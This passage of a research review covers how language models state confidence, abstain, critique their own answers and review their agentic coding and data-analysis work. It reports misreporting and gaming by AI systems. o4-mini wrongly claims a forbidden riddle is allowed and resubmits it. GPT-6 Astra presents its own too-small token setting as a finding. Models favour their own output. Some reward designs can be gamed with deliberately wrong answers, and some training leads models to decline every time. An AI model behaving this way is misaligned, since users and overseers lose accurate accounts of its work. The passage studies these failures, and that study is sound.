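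Models' ability to answer and their willingness to decline still vary separately. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 means that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, or about 69% of those it doesn't get right. The figure is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's scores imply that it gets only about 59% of the questions right, but it beats Fable overall because it gives far fewer wrong answers.

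A high rate of abstention may reflect general caution more than a judgement about the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically reliable for only two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

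### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that answer.

Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. (The earlier section on scoring used these two letters the other way round.) A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which is 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

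p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is right, p. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With accurate confidence, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09. If the model claims 90% confidence in the second answer, its expected reward falls to −0.27.

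Both terms are necessary because, with the Brier term alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. An answer with an accurately stated 80% chance of being correct would earn less, −0.16 on average.

Only some proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic rule penalizes a confident mistake without limit. Under this rule, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that rules with bounded penalties avoid this problem if the reward for correctness has enough weight.

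The new reward still gives no credit for abstaining. A model with a 5% chance of being right scores slightly higher on average by guessing and stating 5% confidence than by abstaining, which scores zero. The system that receives the answer therefore needs a threshold for how much confidence is enough.

### Training with this reward

Damani's group trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many of them. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37. A model that claimed near-certainty every time would get about the same ECE, since 37% of the answers were wrong. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was useless for picking out mistakes. The new reward lowered ECE to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

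On six other sets of questions, average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the new reward. The new reward produced a large improvement, but an average error of 21 points is still too big for many uses. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

This looks inconsistent with the finding by Zeng's group that reinforcement learning improved calibration on reasoning tasks. The kind of reasoning involved may explain the difference. Damani's model wrote only 92 tokens on average when trained for correctness alone, while Zeng's models could write thousands and had already learned to explore alternatives. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models and tasks.

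The researchers also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of a reflection step in which the model analyses its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The results on HotpotQA were:

| Reward in training | Analysis of uncertainty | Accuracy | Average tokens | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 |
| Correctness | Yes | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 |
| Correctness and confidence | No | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 |
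| Correctness and confidence | Yes | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 |

Asking for the analysis more than doubled the output length but barely helped the model trained only for correctness. The training reward had a much larger effect, and the analysis helped most when a model had learned to use it.

A team that can't change the main model could train a second one to predict whether each answer is right. In the same study, such a model had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets. On mathematics problems, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model trained with the new reward did (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). However, this approach requires training and running two large models.

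### Confidence before and after reasoning

Later methods build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues train a model to state its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. Training compares the first number with the model's success rate across its attempts at that question, and the second with whether that particular attempt succeeded.

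On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.211 after training for correctness alone, 0.092 with Damani's reward and 0.028 with CALIBER. The best of the other methods, which also asked for confidence only once, reached 0.059. For a 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER was only slightly ahead of Damani's reward (0.022 against 0.029). The researchers used these same problems to choose which version of each model to report, which probably makes the results for all the methods look slightly better than they should.

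The benefit for the larger model was clearer on GPQA's science questions, where CALIBER's ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.130 for Damani's reward. Swapping the two targets worsened ECE on all three sets of questions outside mathematics for both sizes of model, which supports the idea that the two numbers need different targets. But on SimpleQA, where the models answered only about 5% of questions correctly, CALIBER's ECE was still 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger.

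The two numbers also show how much a model learns from its own reasoning. Outside mathematics, the smaller model's confidence moved in the right direction but only slightly, rising by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 when it was wrong.

CALIBER lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger, compared with training for correctness alone. It also needs a warm-up that trains only the first number, because the other rewards otherwise outweigh the reward for that number. The warm-up took 400 of the smaller model's 500 training steps.

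### Teaching a model to use low numbers

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, so training rarely had a low number to reward. The paper shows that the push towards any particular number i is

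πᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

where πᵢ is how often the model states that number, uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it and ū is the model's average reward. Suppose the true chance is 30%, and the model says 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. The push towards 30% is then about 0.004. If the model said each number half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 70% for the right ones and 20% for the wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. From wrong answers it learns only the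 target confidence, so that it doesn't imitate the faulty reasoning.

Adding this stage before training with Damani's reward lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the other tasks, and accuracy rose by nearly two points on both. The stage also helped four other reinforcement learning methods.

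CalibSFT does not replace reinforcement learning. Used alone, it lowered ECE on the other tasks from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence scores became more realistic on average but less useful for identifying its mistakes. The 50 answers per question also add to the compute needed for training.

### Rewarding abstention directly

Another approach is to reward the model for declining. Arora and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as saying "I don't know" or undoing a change, and 0 for an error. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of success is above c. If c is 0.8, for example, the model should decline unless it is more than 80% likely to succeed.

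Standard training methods can handle this reward badly. In one test, a program could try to solve a maze or walk to a safe square nearby. With c set to 0.4, it soon went to the safe square every time. A model that always declines has no successes to learn from.

The researchers therefore trained models to maximize

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln(1 − P(error))

The first logarithm drops steeply as the chance of success nears zero, so training strongly pushes a model that has stopped attempting problems to attempt them again. On AIME problems, setting c to 0.8 instead of 0 cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 points. The model could solve at most about a fifth of these problems, so it mostly replaced wrong answers with "I don't know". In tests on two small models, this method gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than training with Damani's reward and discarding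 low-confidence answers.

A simpler change is to include unanswerable problems in training. Shi and colleagues found that making them 10% of the training data largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to factual questions.

Most designers use a model that someone else trained, so they can't change its reward. They can change its system prompt, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing when to abstain there helped both chat and reasoning models without causing many needless refusals. A designer can test such a prompt on a particular agent by taking real tasks, removing a necessary file or detail from half of them, and comparing how often the agent declines the incomplete tasks and the complete ones.

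## Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer

Psychologists have tested an exercise similar to self-critique on people. The results depended on whether participants looked for reasons against their answer or only for reasons in its favour.

### Reasons for and against an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave 73 volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first set of questions, the volunteers chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. For the second set, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, so overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. The fall in overconfidence was statistically significant, although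 the rise in accuracy by itself was not.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. After everyone had chosen an answer, one group wrote the best reason for it, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. The calibration score in the table is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, so lower is better.

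| Reason written | Overconfidence, without and with the reason | Calibration score, without and with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| Against | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons had almost no effect, presumably because people already think of them without prompting. The only statistically significant improvement was in the calibration score of the group that wrote reasons against their answer. But the group that wrote one reason for and one against improved by the same amount (0.006), so this experiment is weak evidence that a contrary reason works better alone than alongside a supporting one. The researchers noticed that when people wrote both, the contrary reason often just qualified the supporting one.

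Koriat and colleagues conclude that extra effort helps little unless people spend it looking for contrary reasons. Writing supporting reasons took effort too, but it didn't help. Finding contrary reasons was hard. Of the 66 people who were supposed to write them, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons.

Considering reasons against their answers may make people less confident in general without helping them see which answers to doubt. In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the main reason for it (a correlation of 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

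Later research supports the idea that people search one-sidedly for evidence, but it doesn't always support the remedy. *Known Unknowns* (2015) describes many studies in which people focused on evidence for the hypothesis they had in mind, and argues that confidence also depends on how people treat what they don't know. But when 481 American lawyers predicted whether they would reach their own goals in upcoming trials, those who first listed reasons they might fail were no better calibrated than the rest.

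Mei and colleagues tried something similar on models, asking them to give their five best guesses, with a probability for each, before the final answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model had lower calibration errors with this prompt than with the other prompts, while their accuracy hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became less accurate and less well calibrated. The three improvements fit the earlier finding by Yoon's group that models become more overconfident when the alternatives are removed from their reasoning.

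### The four outcomes of a critique round

A critique round can leave a right answer right, leave a wrong answer wrong, correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the round fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

A round of criticism and revision raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy, *a*, is below *f* / (*f* + *s*), where *f* is the share of wrong answers the critic fixes and *s* is the share of right answers it spoils. If a critic fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, the limit is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. The table shows what this critic does to 1,000 answers at three levels of initial accuracy.

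| Right at first | Stay right | Spoiled | Fixed | Stay wrong | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 570 | 30 | 80 | 320 | 650 |
| 800 | 760 | 40 | 40 | 160 | 800 |
| 900 | 855 | 45 | 20 | 80 | 875 |

A critic that improves a weak model's answers can make a strong model's answers worse, because the strong model has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that could be changed to wrong ones. A designer who upgrades the model should therefore test the critique round again.

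The table also shows how confident a model should be in an answer it keeps after the critique. Assume that the model never replaces one wrong answer with another. In the first row, it keeps 890 answers, of which 570 (64%) are right. Before the critique, 60% of all its answers were right, so finding no fault should raise its confidence by only about four points. If its confidence rises from 60% to 80% instead, it is overconfident by 16 points on those answers, even though the round made it more accurate overall.

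A critic that lowers accuracy can still help identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. In the last row, the model changes 65 answers, and the number of correct ones among them falls from 45 to 20. But only 69% of those 65 were right originally, compared with 91% of the answers it left alone. The designer could keep every original answer and have a person review the 65 that the model changed.

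Some early experiments, such as Renze and Guven's, could not measure how often revision spoiled correct answers, because the models retried only their wrong ones. Results were often disappointing without outside feedback, as in Self-Refine's mathematics test. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis conclude in *Illusions of reflection* (2025), based on research from 2023 and 2024, that many reported gains depended on outside signals, such as software tests, retrieved documents or a message that the answer was wrong. Most of those experiments used models that did not yet produce long reasoning by default, and newer models often check their work without prompting.

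### Most reflections confirm the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied how this built-in checking works in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each place where the reasoning reached a possible answer. The researchers treated the text between two such places as a reflection and compared the answers before and after it.

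More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many first answers were right, so some of this confirmation was appropriate. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more to correct.

The text after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the output, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A small gain in accuracy can be a large reduction in errors. For example, stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer shortened its output by 30% and lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the reflections had removed about a fifth of its errors.

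Training on more reflection didn't make models much better at correcting themselves. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning that stopped at the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The models trained on the longest versions were about four points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, almost entirely because their first answers were better. In another experiment, they varied the share of training examples that contained a successful correction. Whatever the share, after a wrong answer, a trained model's next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

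The study didn't measure confidence, but a reflection that repeats the case for an answer is similar to the supporting reasons in the experiments on people. It adds text in favour of the model's answer without adding new evidence.

Much of this reassurance seems unnecessary for accuracy. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models tended to assign a lower probability to "wait" when it opened a passage that only affirmed earlier steps. Blocking the word whenever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

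### Does checking go with right answers?

Studies that look for signs of checking in written reasoning reach different conclusions. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* examined ten reasoning models on mathematics and science, and found that more reviewing was correlated with lower accuracy, even among answers to the same question. The share of steps that belonged to abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors better. But *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), which analysed 500 samples from five models, found that correct answers more often had an explicit check soon after the model read the problem or after it reached an answer.

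Both findings could be true if the timing of reviews matters more than the amount. A model that is struggling with a problem may keep reviewing its steps, while one that has found a good solution may check it once and stop. Heavy reviewing would then be partly a result of difficulty, so forbidding it wouldn't necessarily improve the answers.

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared how often answers are right when the reasoning contains a particular behaviour and when it doesn't. Across 15 models and six benchmarks, they found that training models to reason makes them correct themselves, test hypotheses and acknowledge uncertainty more often, but that other behaviours are more closely associated with right answers. They recommend checking whether a behaviour is associated with right answers before rewarding it in training.

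That is good advice for improving accuracy, but calibration needs a different test. If a model acknowledges uncertainty mostly when it is wrong, those acknowledgements help people decide which answers to check. But because they accompany wrong answers, a reward based only on a behaviour's association with correctness could train the model to stop making them.

Visible self-correction may also matter more during training than afterwards. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Llama models improved much more from reinforcement learning if they had first been trained on examples of verification and backtracking. The gain depended on the examples containing these behaviours, not on their reaching the right answer. However, *Backtracking is Decorative* examined the internals of one model and found that, before reinforcement learning, it already had the parts that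 track whether the reasoning is going well and produce the words announcing a change of direction. The paper questions whether reinforcement learning raises accuracy through visible backtracking. Neither result shows that an extra critique round would help a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

### Repeating a mistake after explaining it

Many tasks that people give to agents, unlike mathematics problems, have many acceptable answers and several rules to obey. Weatherhead and colleagues tested self-critique on such a task. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. The models were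 not allowed to reuse existing test questions.

After each failure, the model was told which items had failed, explained why, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. When the second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way 85% of the time, but a few kinds of failure were so common that about 75% would be expected to match by chance.

Much of the improvement may have come from having a second try. If every failed item had the same 23% chance of success on the second attempt as on the first, the total would be 23% + 77% × 23%, or about 41%, which is close to the observed 44%. This comparison is rough because some models and sessions did better than others. Another result also suggests that the second try mattered more than the advice: an instruction just to replace the failed items worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written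 advice. The third kind, a full explanation of the failure, did better by roughly one item.

Reflection appeared to help more when the models could find and adapt existing trick questions than when they had to invent new ones. The same calculation predicts 49% for finding questions (the actual result was 60%) and 31% for inventing them (the actual result was 28%).

One of the models, o4-mini, planned to use a riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake. It noted that it must not copy items from the test, wrongly decided that the riddle wasn't one of them, and submitted it. On the second attempt, it defended the choice and submitted the riddle again. A user who read only the reasoning might have believed that the model had checked for copying. For rules like this one, comparing the answer with a list of forbidden items is safer than asking the model whether it has complied.

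The study used three models as graders, and people who checked a sample agreed with them only moderately. It also covers just one unusual task. Its most useful lesson for a designer is to include a plain retry as a control, because a critique round that does no better than a retry uses more compute without improving the result.

### Higher confidence in one's own answer

Self-review is also difficult because a model tends to rate an answer as more likely to be right when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Chat systems label each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either the user's part or the model's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

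Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on multiple-choice questions and measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to the word "true", a percentage, and a choice of phrase from "very low" to "very high". On average, confidence was 16, 18 and 27 points higher, respectively, when the answer was presented as the model's own. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The researchers call this *ownership bias*.

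In the main experiment, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so the model had not chosen most of the answers attributed to it. They suggest that a model assumes it must have had grounds for an answer attributed to it. This inference would be reasonable in ordinary use, since a model usually gives the answer it finds most likely. But it adds nothing when the model has already considered the question, and in this experiment it raised confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

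The remedy is to present the answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence. This requires no training and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. The effect also appeared in mathematics and in questions without listed options, though it was usually smaller.

The model was still overconfident when the answers weren't presented as its own. Its confidence in the four options, only one of which could be right, added up to between 135% and 243%, compared with 198% to 315% when they were presented as its own. The prompts also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the label may not explain the whole difference. The study reports calibration and Brier scores but not AUROC, so it doesn't show whether changing the label helps identify wrong answers or only lowers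 confidence in all of them.

Arguing for a position can raise confidence further. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions over three rounds and privately stated their chance of winning after each speech. When a model debated an identical copy of itself, average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Two opponents can't both have a 75% chance of winning, so the models were overconfident regardless of who won.

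Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% brought their average opening estimate to 50.0%, but the average still rose to 57.1% by the end of the debate. The timing of the estimates may have contributed to the increase, since each model gave its estimate after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's. A well-calibrated model would still have allowed for an equally good reply. The models also had to defend an assigned side, unlike in an ordinary critique, where a model is free to abandon its answer. Even so, the experiment gives reason not to rely on the confidence a model reports after being asked to defend its answer.

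### A second look in a fresh context

Mei and colleagues tested whether a model can judge its confidence better by reading its reasoning in a new session. The model answered a question and stated its confidence. In the new session, it received the question, the answer and the reasoning, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. It could not revise the answer, so accuracy stayed the same and any change in expected calibration error (ECE) came from the new confidence estimates.

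The researchers compared three prompts. The first was neutral and asked the model to think about the reasoning and give its confidence. The second asked it to identify flaws first. The third also asked for flaws but left out the original confidence so that the model would not just stay close to it.

In one example, a model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 based on recalled details of their careers, with 75% confidence. The correct answer was 1969. When asked to look for flaws, it identified its reliance on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

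On average across three models and three difficult question sets, the neutral prompt slightly worsened ECE, while both flaw-seeking prompts improved it. The improvement was largest on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions where longer reasoning had worsened calibration. This resembles the experiments on people, where extra effort helped only when participants looked for reasons their answers might be wrong.

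The average combines very different results from different models. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially with the flaw-seeking prompts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its confidence estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. On a chemistry question that both o3-mini and Claude answered wrongly, o3-mini kept its confidence at 95% after the neutral prompt but lowered it to 75% and 80% after the two flaw-seeking prompts. Claude's confidence rose from 90% to 95% after each of the three prompts.

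Nobody knows why Claude reacted differently. It was the best calibrated of the models at the start, so it had less overconfidence to correct, but that doesn't explain why its confidence rose. The result shows that a fresh session and an instruction to find flaws are not always enough to reduce overconfidence. If the reviewer finds the reasoning convincing, the review can raise confidence in the answer instead.

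The flaw-seeking prompts may also have worked partly by making the models less confident in general. On StrategyQA, where the first answers were more often right, the prompt that hid the original confidence slightly worsened ECE, as one would expect if it lowered good confidence estimates along with bad ones. The study doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell how much of the effect was a general drop in confidence. The same question arises with bug-finding prompts for coding agents.

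## Having an agent review its work or store lessons from failure

Reviewing a finished job is harder than criticising a single answer. An agent that repairs software may change several files, and whether the repair works can depend on code the agent never opened. The finished work also tends to look competent, so its faults are easy to miss.

### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested reviews of this kind on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. The average task involves changing 107 lines of code across about four files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and software tests determined which patches worked.

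Separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during an ordinary review of the finished patch, and during a review in which they were told to look for bugs. All of them could read and search files, but none could run the code or its tests. The table shows the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Patches that worked | Estimate before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
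|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate was well above the success rate, and the errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. An operator who automatically accepted any patch rated 70% or higher after an ordinary review would accept 72% of the broken patches.

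A reviewer that could run tests would probably do better, so these results apply to reviews that only read the work.

The ordinary reviewers had strictly more information than the agents that gave estimates beforehand, yet they were slightly worse at separating good patches from bad ones for all three models. The difference could easily be chance. The intervals for Claude's AUROC overlap, at 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. If the two methods were equally good, all three models would still do worse as reviewers about one time in eight. These results don't clearly show that reading the patch helped.

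Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the task was to add a new dark-mode option to the browser qutebrowser. The agent that judged the task beforehand gave it a 45% chance of success, because the exact name of a Chromium setting would be hard to know without looking it up. The reviewer saw sensible-looking code and gave the patch an 82% chance, but it failed.

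The researchers also write that reviewers were less well calibrated than agents that gave estimates beforehand. Their figures support this only for GPT, whose ECE rose from 0.35 before the work to 0.42 after it. Claude's barely changed, and Gemini's improved from 0.77 to 0.66 because its estimates beforehand were already almost as high as possible.

### Doubts during the work

If an agent could tell partway through that a task was going badly, an operator could stop it early or call a person. To test whether agents can do this, Kaddour and colleagues had an agent read the record of the work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps and estimate the chance of success each time.

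As the work went on, GPT's average confidence fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67% and Claude's from 58% to 17%. By the last check, Claude was underconfident by ten points. But confidence fell for successful and failed tasks alike, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other.

Claude's confidence fell further on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), so stopping the runs with the largest drops would have stopped more of the successful ones. Gemini's results were somewhat more encouraging. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the second and third, but the size of its confidence drop had no significant relationship with the outcome.

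Claude's average estimate of the chance of success was 17% three quarters of the way through the work, but 61% when a reviewer read the finished patch. This may be because the record of the work includes false starts and failed commands, while the patch contains only what the agent kept. Nobody has tested whether giving the reviewer both would improve its estimate.

### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

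With an ordinary review prompt, the reviewer judges whether the patch is correct. The bug-finding prompt defines the reviewer's job as finding problems. The reviewer must explore the surrounding code, look for edge cases and ways the patch could fail, and report what it finds before giving an estimate.

One task was to add another identifier for some books to the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The patch added one line, which put the identifier on the list of fields that the site requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer noted that the site handles other identifiers the same way and gave the patch 85%.

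The bug-finding reviewer followed the data one step further and found that the function that assembles the response doesn't copy the new field, so the site would fetch the identifier and then leave it out. It gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had access to the same files but stopped once it saw that the patch resembled working code. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the prompt uncovers a real fault.

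Across the 100 tasks, the prompt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of broken patches that received 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. A review took 23.4 steps instead of 12.7 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount whether the patches worked (11 points) or not (12 points). Platt scaling the estimates from ordinary reviews gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt, and required no further review. But GPT's original estimates carried so little information that the corrected ones were presumably all close to 35%, so they would still be little help in choosing which patches to check.

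The prompt may have helped the other two models distinguish broken patches from working ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on broken patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The difference between broken and working patches was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude). A team using Claude therefore has some reason to try the longer review, but a team that uses GPT-5.2 Codex and has a record of past outcomes would do better to use that record to correct the ordinary estimates.

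Another option is to combine the estimate made beforehand with the one from the ordinary review. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32, with an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher raised ECE to 0.44 but gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best of any method for GPT. Claude showed the same pattern. This may be luck, given so few tasks, but a designer who looked only at calibration would miss the higher AUROC.

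Agreement between different models isn't much reassurance either. Before work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a predicted success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Whether models favour their own work

Favouritism toward their own model's patches can't be the main cause of the reviewers' overconfidence, because they were overconfident about both models' patches. Kaddour and colleagues tested for favouritism on 25 tasks. GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's. Both gaps may partly reflect real quality, since GPT's patches worked more often overall. The overconfidence is also unlikely to come from models' tendency to trust answers that appear in their own part of a conversation, because these reviewers received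 the patch as another agent's work.

These reviewers had not done the work themselves, unlike a person looking back on a task. Cash and colleagues (2025) found that people corrected their estimates after doing a task, but language models did not. Asking for the estimate in the same session where the model did the work may therefore not fix the problem.

### Reviewing a data analysis

Tests can show whether a patch works, but a data analysis often has no known correct answer to check against. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) instead examined whether an agent's conclusions stayed consistent when it repeated the analysis. GPT-5.2 Codex answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets, on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). One question was whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards.

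The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with small changes that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as new column names, irrelevant extra columns or a hint about the expected answer. The researchers then shuffled every column separately, which destroyed any relationship in the data, and the agent did another 100 analyses.

A supervising agent read the analyses and their code. It estimated how many of 100 repetitions, each with slightly different but reasonable decisions, would give a more positive answer than the original. The rank correlation between these estimates and the actual results was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

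Most of the supervisor's estimates were between 30 and 70. This is a different problem from the coding reviewers' overconfidence, since someone with no idea how an analysis compares with others should say about 50. The estimates were cautious, but they did little to help the user decide which analyses to trust.

By repeating the analysis, the researchers found that a "yes" was not well supported for six of the 11 datasets, although a single run could produce one for any of them. About five runs were enough to classify most datasets, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. When the agent found a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Repeating the analysis won't reveal an error if the agent reaches the same wrong conclusion every time.

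### Newer models on longer jobs

The models in these experiments are about a year old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested newer ones on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In the first round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

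A review should catch mistakes like one GPT-6 Astra made while running a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do, without questioning its own settings.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in the next round, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference is poorly suited to choosing between its own draft and someone else's. However, Epoch graded whole jobs and did not compare agents with and without a review step, so the results don't measure how much a review would have helped.

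An agent may also notice a problem and fail to fix it. *R&D World* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to investigate the central question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors then graded the results. The agents' reviews of their own work raised many of the problems that the graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

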